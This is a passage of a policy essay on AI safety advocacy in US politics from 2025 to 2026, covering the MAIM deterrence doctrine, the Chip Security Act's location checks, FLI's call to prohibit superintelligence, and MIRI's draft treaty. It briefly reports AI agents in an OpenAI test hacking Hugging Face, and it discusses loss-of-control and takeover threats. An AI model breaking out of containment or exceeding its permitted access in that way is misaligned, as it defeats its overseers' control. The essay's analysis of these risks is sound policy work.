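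### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

The most ambitious version of the security argument is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper rejects three simpler policies: leaving developers alone, a moratorium, and an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It proposes combining deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes making advanced chips in the US.

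The original part of "Superintelligence Strategy" is its argument about deterrence. Suppose the US is close to building superintelligence and China is not. China would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the US lost control of it, and if the US kept control, it might gain weapons that defeat China's nuclear deterrent. China therefore has reason to stop the project either way, and the US would have the same reason if China were ahead. Each country can expect the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, which should deter both from making one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

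The sabotage would escalate, perhaps starting with spying and covert interference that spoils a training run, then moving to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical attacks on data centres. To keep this from turning into war, the strategy recommends that states tell each other in advance what they would do, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

Hendrycks was more explicit with an audience of safety researchers. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks wrote that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be a mistake because its data centres would be easy to find and rivals would destroy them. This is hard to reconcile with the dominance frame, since AE Studio had offered alignment as the way to win lasting dominance and Hendrycks was telling the same government that trying to win it would provoke an attack.

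Critics soon questioned whether the threat would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, compared the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence. The first problem is the red line that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. But automation increases gradually, so no single day's progress would clearly justify an attack, and a foreign government would struggle to see that progress. To solve this, the strategy would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis found this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

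The second problem he raises is that sabotage mostly causes delays. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. The risk of a delay may not deter a government that believes it could gain permanent safety or world domination.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers, raised a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argued that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on. They also worried that states might attack too early, based on poor intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably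 make any such arrangement temporary.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. For example, Russia might attack an American superintelligence project even if no one had proposed deterrence. They also denied that deterrence needs an exact red line, since the US has never defined which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They accepted that a determined state might continue, but argued that it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

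This reply is stronger on ambiguity than on delay. The original paper promised deterrence, and slowing a rival is a more modest result. Deterrence also depends on several things going right. In a review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimated a chance of about 70% that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, Delaney gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the US would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one person's guesses, but a sceptic of deterrence needs to doubt only one of the three steps.

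The proposal also conflicts with another part of the security agenda. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that sabotage deters only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and damage them. Hendrycks partly accepts this, and thinks protecting against criminals and insiders matters much more than protecting against the best state hackers. Other security specialists want AI projects secured against all intruders. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes the physical, personnel, supply chain and cyber weaknesses of American AI projects. A senator would find it much easier to support fixing these weaknesses than to explain why China's spies should keep some access.

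Even so, the strategy gave safety advocates an argument for restraint based on the national interest, which they had lacked. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *Time* that countries which agreed to stop frontier AI development should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Many readers saw this as proof of extremism. Two years later a former head of Google co-wrote a paper that contemplated attacks on data centres, and security experts debated the idea as a problem in deterrence theory.

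### What the security think tanks already wanted

Think tanks such as RAND and CNAS already used the vocabulary of security because they had long studied weapons, espionage and trade in sensitive technology. Three of the measures they discuss are also ones the safety movement has long requested.

Export controls on advanced chips limit what China can train, and a safety advocate may value them because an agreement is easier to reach with fewer competitors at the frontier. Protecting model weights prevents theft, and so stops thieves from running a powerful model with its safeguards removed. Government testing can reveal whether a model helps people make weapons, and the same testers could look for deception, though CAISI does not list it among its stated priorities.

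The measures do not all need the same kind of political support. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to protect and reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Rocco's announcement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The group had endorsed the bill. It is hard to imagine the Senate voting unanimously to require tests of American models for loss of control.

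Some security analysts have gone further and argued that safety is a source of national strength. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats AI competition as a marathon in which each country's result is its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that recovers well from AI accidents could therefore benefit more overall than a rival that builds the most advanced system first. Jackson reasons from scenarios and the theory of accidents in complex systems, so the paper shows that this outcome is possible but does not measure an effect. Unlike AE Studio's argument, Jackson's would still hold if safety measures were expensive.

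### One measure under two descriptions: location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, illustrates the difference that a change of argument makes. It would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted.

One method is to time how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

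Location checks serve safety by helping governments verify agreements. Training the most powerful models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that knows where the chips are has a good idea of who could be training one. Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks among the measures that could let rivals verify each other's promises, and they doubt that wary states would agree to halt development without some way to detect cheating. Delaney recommends research on verification for the same reason, regardless of one's position in the deterrence debate. To verify such agreements, the checks would have to cover American chips in American data centres, and the other side would need to trust the results.

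The argument had already narrowed by the time Hendrycks presented his paper to safety researchers. He aimed the checks mainly at rogue states and criminals, and thought the great powers could all support that. He compared chips with nuclear material, saying the US wants Russia to know where its uranium is because neither country wants terrorists to have it.

In Congress the target became China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's organisation, argued that location checks would make the country more competitive. Without them, it said, officials must either restrict chip exports, which helps Chinese chipmakers, or approve the exports and accept smuggling. It argued that American companies could sell more chips abroad if the checks were in place, and that "American AI stays dominant globally" as a result. The same checks could also help to verify a pause, but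 the Action Fund promoted them as a way to increase sales.

The new argument attracted people the old one would not have reached. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill would advance Trump's AI Action Plan. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, published a favourable commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Democrats including Representative Bill Foster and Senator Elizabeth Warren also supported the bill.

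It also produced a narrower law than an arms controller would write. The version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, but not chips that stay in the United States. Its purpose is to detect illegal diversion to "destinations of concern". Knowing a chip's location would not reveal how it is being used.

The Chip Security Act changed further as it met industry resistance and moved slowly through Congress. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), moved the deadline for the main requirement from 180 days after enactment to one year. That draft still required "location verification", whereas the 2026 text requires a mechanism that can reveal diversion. Timed signals would comply, but so would site visits, and the Department of Commerce would choose the method, as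 Laiba Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman calls herself an amateur reader of the bill, but her main complaint is strong. The text calls for "periodic" visits, and a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

The industry called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, who worked on the bill's technical side, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

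On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for attaching the chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last one needed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet voted, but the chances look good because it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the main requirement.

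This is probably still a good trade for a safety advocate. Tracking technology that works and inspectors who know how to use it would help anyone who later negotiated an agreement with China. But Congress would have to pass a different law to extend the checks to American data centres, and legislators who voted to stop Chinese smuggling will not have agreed to that.

### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in early 2025 that officials would see through an attempt to relabel AI safety as security. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* imagines "Paulus, head of AI security" asking Congress to limit open-source models and guard against loss of control. Congress soon notices that he resembles "Saulus, head of AI safety", who asked for the same things in 2023. When asked what the difference is, Paulus has no good answer, because he chose the word "security"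 to appeal to Republicans.

Leicht thinks relabelling would have worked better two years earlier. In 2023 politicians recognised that they knew little about AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025 they had opinions, and an aide could quickly find out which side a visiting expert had taken on California's AI safety bill. Safety advocates had also already added secure data centres and tough export controls to their proposals, but were still seen as Biden-era regulators. Leicht thinks they must give something up to win bipartisan support, and he asks which of their 2023 recommendations they would drop. He especially doubts that a movement can present itself as a security movement while still warning about arms races.

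The best reply to this objection is that a senator can judge the Chip Security Act by what it says, regardless of what its supporters wanted in 2023. That answers part of the objection, but it does not show that presenting AI safety as security worked, because members of Congress who feared China had their own reasons to want chips tracked. A test of Leicht's claim would need a measure that only safety advocates wanted.

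Some advocates also made concessions. The table compares the two main proposals with demands that were common in the safety movement in 2023.

| Demand | AE Studio | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or pause AI development | Dropped | Rejects a moratorium, but wants states to deter the most dangerous projects |
| Restrict the release of powerful open models | Dropped, at least until open models lead the field | Kept in effect for the most advanced models, whose weights it wants to keep from rogue actors |
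| Penalise developers that neglect safety | Dropped in favour of incentives | Prefers incentives for safeguards against misuse |
| Warn against a race for superintelligence | Replaced with a call to lead on both capability and safety | Kept, and restated as a risk of sabotage and war |
| Prevent loss of control | Kept | Kept |

AE Studio gave up nearly everything that Paulus asks for in Leicht's example, which makes it the clearest answer to his question, though it was new to policy work and so had less of a past to renounce. Hendrycks and colleagues made the more interesting change by keeping the warning about races that Leicht thought would be hardest to fit and giving security officials their own reason to believe it. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund then told the White House that the same strategy would help the US "stay ahead in the race", so an official who read both documents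 might reasonably wonder which one to believe.

In 2024 the action fund co-sponsored the California bill that the governor vetoed. A year later its public case rested on chips, deterrence and competitiveness. Its agenda had changed as well as its wording, although it still included loss of control among its concerns. Coefficient Giving changed less. It used the language of security to recruit advisers in Washington but kept its older aims. Leicht's objection applies most directly to this kind of change, where the wording is new but the aims are not.

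Many people also kept the old demands alongside the new ones. According to FAR.AI's announcement, speakers at the 2025 conference presented both Foster's chip legislation and New York's RAISE Act, a state bill to require safety plans and outside audits. Leicht had advised the movement to keep its distance from such state bills.

His objection has little force against RAND or CNAS, which were working on security long before 2025 and did not have to relabel their work. They are also under less pressure to repeat the administration's language, and some of their experts reject its central aim. In April 2026 two RAND analysts wrote that an all-out race to AGI "poses serious national security risks" for the US. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be a catastrophe, so that the US has less reason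 to race.

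## The case for openly opposing the goal of AI dominance

Advocates who argue for safety measures on national security grounds can think the race unwise without saying so. Open opponents believe this silence concedes the main question, whether to race at all. They argue that if nobody can reliably control an AI system far more capable than people, the first country to build one doesn't win anything. Racing also leaves researchers less time to learn how to control such a system. And advocates who have spent years explaining how their measures will help America win are badly placed to ask for a halt later, because a rival will always seem close behind.

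The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has publicly opposed the goal of AI dominance. Its leader, Anthony Aguirre (2025), set out the argument at length in *Keep the Future Human* on 5 March 2025. He mentions the revocation of Biden's order only in footnotes, and his argument would apply to any government that wanted to be first.

### Why a race might have no winner

Aguirre defines AGI as combining autonomy, generality, and intelligence (competence at mental tasks), a combination that only people now have. Governments racing towards AGI assume that, as with other technologies, the state that builds it will control it and grow stronger by having more of it. Aguirre thinks both assumptions are probably false.

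Aguirre illustrates the control problem with a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than their boss. The executive would soon lose track of the company. With superintelligence the gap would be far wider, and Aguirre compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors, which couldn't direct the company even if the bylaws required everyone to obey it. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs, roughly, as many independent settings as the system has ways to vary.

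Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. Ashby's law doesn't prove that control is impossible either, since people often steer complicated systems by controlling only the few outcomes they care about. It is harder to dispute his more modest claim that developers can reward a system for acting as if it cares about people, but nobody has a method, even in theory, for making sure that it does. The case against racing requires only that this claim is true and that a race won't leave enough time to find a method.

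He then considers how a race could end once it has begun, and finds four possibilities:

- The racers agree to stop, or someone forces them to.
- One of them builds AGI first and stops the others.
- They destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

AI dominance requires one country to build AGI first and then stop its rivals, who could otherwise build it a few months later. Aguirre can't find a peaceful way to stop them. Using superior weapons would mean war, and cyberattacks would escalate into one. He dismisses the idea that an AI could talk rivals into giving up as "magical thinking". Other nuclear powers would also see that a country was about to win and try to steal or wreck its project. An uncontrolled system would threaten everyone, but even solving the alignment problem would not make the race safe, because a system under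 one country's firm control would still threaten every rival.

In the same month, Hendrycks and his co-authors based their doctrine of deterrence on much the same observation, which Aguirre treats as a reason not to race. Both arguments depend on foreign governments feeling threatened by an American project. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China, the most important of them, would feel threatened, which leaves a fair chance that it wouldn't. In that case the US might win the race without a war, but it would still have to control what it had built.

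FLI also argues that the race gives companies an excuse to resist regulation. Before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, gave AI researchers a short talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, describing three tactics their employers' lobbyists were using. He said the companies distract officials with minor issues, such as OpenAI's request for a tax credit for training data centre ventilation engineers. They also present any government action as surrender to China. Finally, they complain of a "fragmented regulatory environment", which Brakel interprets as a call to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

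Brakel drew on the more than 8,000 submissions to the White House's consultation, but he gave examples rather than a count. He thought the companies were behaving as anyone should expect, given their duty to shareholders, but he criticized their inconsistency, because the same firms describe enormous risks on podcasts. In a sharper example from Aguirre, Meta argued that America must cement its technological leadership and should do so by openly releasing its most powerful models, which would also make them available to America's rivals.

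The weakest part of the case is the claim that advocates who accept the aim of winning can't later ask for a halt, and the history Aguirre himself recounts counts against it. Late in the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union realised that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, which Aguirre describes as the discovery that they were in a "suicide race". They then agreed to cut their weapons after racing for decades.

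But those governments had time to change their minds. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model AI treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI writes in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two. If that is right, an advocate who plans to argue for winning now and for stopping later may not have time to switch.

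### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 FLI turned the argument into a single sentence that other people could sign. Signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until both of these conditions hold:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable.
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

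That sentence is the whole of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, apart from a paragraph of context. The sentence does not mention China, a treaty or any government. It is also narrower than Aguirre's essay, in which he wants to prevent AGI as well as superintelligence.

Both conditions are demanding, but FLI does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or which poll or vote would count as buy-in. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The context paragraph describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while FLI's announcement uses "most", which developers would presumably achieve sooner. A legislator would have to choose between the two definitions. This vagueness probably helped FLI gather signatures, since people who disagree about the details could still sign.

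The range of signers was unusually wide. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities signed on the first day. FLI's announcement, now dated 2026 on its website as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), names many of them, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Prince Harry. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed the same text as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known media figures on the American right. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

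Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network gave FLI a supporting quotation a few months after arguing for an alliance with supporters of rapid AI development. Evidently, the same person can use the security frame and also support open opposition.

Members of the public could sign too. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported more than 15,000 signatures by that evening, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter soon reported over 50,000. The statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's website gives 134,015, which is probably a more recent count. Either total shows that the idea has spread widely, but a politician who wants to know whether it is respectable will care more about the few hundred prominent names.

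FLI published a national poll alongside the statement. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, cited the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who reject the status quo may be unsure about a race or may want only modest rules. The 64% figure is the better one to cite, and it is still a clear majority.

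Tegmark also said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. Russell, in the same announcement, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The statement can be read either way. Governments forbid the sale of a new medicine until regulators approve it, and few people call this a ban on medicine. But drug regulators publish what a company must prove, and the statement includes no such criteria.

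### What FLI still wants built

Critics could easily mistake FLI's position for hostility to American technology, and its leaders work hard to prevent this. Aguirre wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that people can reliably control or that lack at least one of AGI's three properties, which are high autonomy, generality and capability. An expert system for a single science would qualify, and so would a general assistant that can't act on its own. He would use liability law to push developers towards such tools. Makers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm the systems caused, whether or not the makers were at fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Makers of more limited systems would be liable only for their own mistakes.

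He admits that people would wait longer for cures to diseases, and calls this "a real cost". He answers that humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. This argument is strong for future generations but weaker for people who are ill now.

FLI's security proposals could have come from a Washington think tank. Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable and trustworthy systems instead of a "Manhattan project" for AGI. The government would pay for security features on AI chips, building on the existing export controls. It would also fund mathematical proofs that a program has a certain property, such as a working off-switch, and use AI to rewrite vulnerable software. Brakel's wish list for the AI Action Plan, which he gave in the same talk, includes tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and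 it overlaps with the work Lutnick gave CAISI. Unlike Lutnick, Brakel wanted the tests to be mandatory, and he also wanted a shutdown mechanism in every model and a moratorium on self-replication and self-improvement.

This position depends on a boundary around Tool AI that may not hold. Aguirre concedes that work on any one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Companies were already turning their assistants into agents when he wrote. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September, Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* that AI companies had "already lost control of their products". The incident is good evidence that a leading company failed to contain its agents, though not that containment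 is impossible. It also suggests that some leading models no longer fit the description of a tool, so FLI's promise to keep useful AI covers less of what the companies are building than it did in early 2025.

FLI's demands grew firmer over the same period. In September 2026, Aguirre called on every country to require a licence before a company develops or releases an AI system, to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market, and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. He repeated that controllable tools could cure diseases and drive scientific discovery.

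### Two groups of opponents with different reasons

MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler premise, concentrating on loss of control. Aguirre also warns of lost jobs, concentrated power and great power war, and he allows that a carefully governed AGI might go well under other circumstances. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) opens by claiming that if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI using present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. The preamble of the model treaty refers to "the deaths of all people".

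If one project anywhere could kill everyone, national rules are not enough. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team published a draft accord, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the US and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. This plan depends much more on diplomacy than Aguirre's does. He also wants the US and China to agree on limits, but he would start at home with liability and reporting rules that any country could adopt immediately.

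A different kind of opposition came from the People's AI Action Plan, which more than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups launched in July 2025, days before the White House published its own plan. According to the announcement from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, members included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the Consumer Federation of America and Friends of the Earth. FLI and MIRI are not on the member list.

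The coalition objects to who writes the rules for AI and who profits from it. In *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*, the consumer group Public Citizen's version of the announcement, the president of National Nurses United complains that hospitals use untested AI on patients to cut labour costs. Other members worry about policing, immigration enforcement, children's screens and pollution from data centres. The announcement does not mention superintelligence or extinction. The coalition does not reject American leadership, but insists that American AI "must deliver first and foremost for the American people". Despite its name, the plan is mostly a statement of aims, and the coalition left the concrete policies to its member groups.

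If engineers found a way to make AI perfectly obedient, MIRI would lose its main reason for a halt. FLI would lose one of its reasons but could still point to war and concentrated power. The coalition's case would barely change, because an obedient system serves whoever owns it, and a hospital could use one to replace nurses. If instead the public owned the leading AI companies and shared their profits, much of the coalition's complaint would lose its force, but MIRI would be as alarmed as before.

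These differences haven't prevented cooperation. Ekō belongs to the coalition and collected signatures for FLI's statement. In March 2026, Ekō, the American Federation of Teachers and FLI all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Such an alliance can probably agree on company liability and independent oversight. It would find it harder to agree on a treaty limiting computation, since many members joined because of harms from existing AI systems.

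### Whether China would stop

Every advocate of a halt has to answer the question in the title of Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). The record isn't encouraging. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown*, reported in September 2026 that Beijing had dismissed such calls as "fear-mongering" in a three-sentence statement.

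Aguirre replies that China only needs to understand its own interest to stop, and needs no goodwill towards America. If nobody can control superintelligence, the Chinese Communist Party would lose control of China by building it. He wants each government to reach this conclusion independently, after which a treaty would assure each that the other was not cheating. Abecassis, one of the MIRI authors, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance and points out that former enemies have formed such alliances against an urgent common threat.

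This reply explains why China would stop if its leaders shared FLI's view of the danger. It gives no reason to think they do, and their public statement suggests they don't. Beijing was dismissing American billionaires, though, not an offer from the US government, which had made none. Trump told the UN that same month that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and each government's refusal makes it easier for the other to refuse.

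Disagreements about China often stem from disagreements about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence has a 90% chance of escaping its makers has little reason to want an American lead, because the makers' nationality will hardly matter, while someone who puts the risk at 10% may reasonably want America to take that chance before China does. FLI and MIRI would have to convince officials in Washington, and probably in Beijing too, that loss of control is likely before their reply on China could persuade many of them.

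### Whether anyone could check a halt

Aguirre answers that governments could enforce a limit through a handful of hardware companies. Only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and only a few firms design them.

Besides the location checks in the Chip Security Act, he describes several features that manufacturers could build into chips. A chip could block connections to chips not on an approved list, which would limit the size of a computing cluster. It could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. It could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used in a training run.

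He would use these tools to cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, ten times the level at which Biden's order had required reports. No developer had used that much when he wrote. A second cap would limit how fast a model could run, starting at 10^20 operations per second.

He acknowledges that a cap on computation would become less effective over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for the most capable AI systems fell at the same rate, a developer could match the capped system after five years with about one hundredth of the computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and as chips got cheaper, ordinary computers would eventually reach it. Hardware limits might therefore hold for some years, but probably not for decades.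 He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

MIRI's restrictions on research would slow this erosion, because better algorithms come from research, but compliance with them is much harder to check than a chip count. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to verify compliance, and particularly to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors can find a building full of chips by its power supply and purchases, but a small team can work on a new idea without a large power supply or large purchases.

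Critics are right that nobody can promise complete verification today, but an agreement may not need it if inspectors can detect large violations early enough for other countries to respond. Deterrence by sabotage, the main alternative, also needs inspections.

### Influence, and the money behind the stance

The practical objection to open opposition is that officials will stop listening to the organisation. An administration that has made dominance its official aim has little reason to consult people who call that aim suicidal. Anyone who expects the decisive years for AI to fall before 2029 may think it better to win small measures from this government than to argue correctly for large ones it is unlikely to adopt.

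FLI still sent the White House its own recommendations for the AI Action Plan, and an official could have accepted several items on Brakel's list without accepting the rest. FLI also had other audiences. Bannon and Beck reach many Trump voters whom a safety researcher would never reach, and their signatures make it harder to dismiss the prohibition as a project of the left. If advocates only ever ask for what the current government will grant, nobody builds support for anything stronger.

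The idea had moved closer to mainstream politics by the second half of 2026. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills in the US and Britain sought to ban superintelligent AI. Later that month, *TIME* published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026). In October, campaigners launched Team Human, a movement for an international agreement to slow AI, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the launch in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In November, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted a congresswoman who asked how many more warnings from AI companies' own engineers Congress needed before it would regulate.

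FLI can't claim credit for all of this, because the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from inside the industry would have alarmed people without its campaign. A bill may also never become law. Trump's speech at the UN suggests that almost a year of signatures from prominent people had not changed the administration's position on an international agreement. The objection therefore holds for influence over this White House but looks weaker for influence over legislators and the public.

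FLI can accept that trade more easily than most groups because it has an endowment, which it can spend without asking anyone to renew a grant. A group that depends on grants has to satisfy a funder every year or two, and funders of policy work often judge a group by its access to officials. If a group loses that access by publicly attacking the government's central aim, its next application is harder to write. A director with salaries to pay may therefore soften a statement without any request or threat from a funder.

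The effect is stronger when one funder dominates a field. A group that campaigned for a prohibition and applied to Coefficient Giving would be asking Watney to fund a policy he considers premature. It could look for other donors, as MIRI does by asking the public for money, but there may be too few of them. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, ran out of money in 2025.

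FLI doesn't depend on an outside funder to renew its support, and it makes grants of its own. This independence lets it maintain a position that may be right but is unwelcome in Washington. It would also let FLI continue a mistaken campaign just as easily.

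## The case for winning voters, states and conservatives first

A third group of advocates wants to win over so many voters, state legislators and conservatives that any government would have to regulate AI companies, whatever it thought about China. This group doesn't lead with the security arguments that some advocates use to persuade the current government, or with open opponents' argument that the government's main aim is a mistake.

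Their case rests on 2025, when safety groups lost most of their gains along with the officials who had listened to them. A law that voters want is harder to undo, and states can pass such laws without federal approval. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress until the 2026 elections, so a movement without Republican allies could pass very little at the federal level.

The approach also lets advocates avoid the hardest arguments in the field. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about loss of control can both want AI companies to answer to somebody without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. Their agreement is harder to maintain once someone proposes a specific law, as two members of Congress did in June 2026.

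### Conservatives who speak to conservatives

The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit, began in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign that tailored its messages to different political audiences, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser in the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and federal spending. He had run campaigns for Republican members of Congress, including Senator John Cornyn.

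Campaigns ordinarily vary their advertisements by audience, which is a problem only if their demands vary too. The Alliance's demands seem fairly steady. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Steinhauser defended both outside audits of AI companies and the states' role in regulating them. His colleague Caleb Knapp made much the same case to business readers in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). The Alliance also runs a website that counts jobs lost partly to AI, more than 127,000 by April 2026. Job losses worry voters in both parties, though they have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

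Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, took a harder message to the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including many administration staff, and JD Vance had made his name partly through speeches at earlier meetings. Miller posted the text of his talk on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

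He told the audience that superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. In his experience many people find extinction too speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area programmers. AI systems would cross the country's "digital borders", take jobs, multiply and never assimilate. Families would live on welfare and depend on AI companies to keep paying for it.

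Miller made the same demand as the open opponents, that all countries stop developing superintelligence at once, but he gave a different list of what was at stake. His answer on China is much the same as Aguirre's.

Miller also attacked some of his audience's enemies. He described "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong from which many AI safety researchers come, as part of a cult that awaits a machine god, and he wanted society to shame anyone who tries to build superintelligence. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on LessWrong, thought this would lead listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on AI safety. Miller replied that regulation and treaties weren't enough, and that moral stigma was the main power his side had. He reported good questions and interest from conservative media, which suggests that people listened, but he named no official who changed position.

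Humans First's origins have caused it more trouble. It grew out of a Center for AI Safety project and got its early money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). It began as a cross-party group. In March 2026 it brought dozens of New Yorkers to a church hall. Participants included an associate of Steve Bannon and an organiser known for his work in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally beside the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said the left and the right work too differently to share an organisation.

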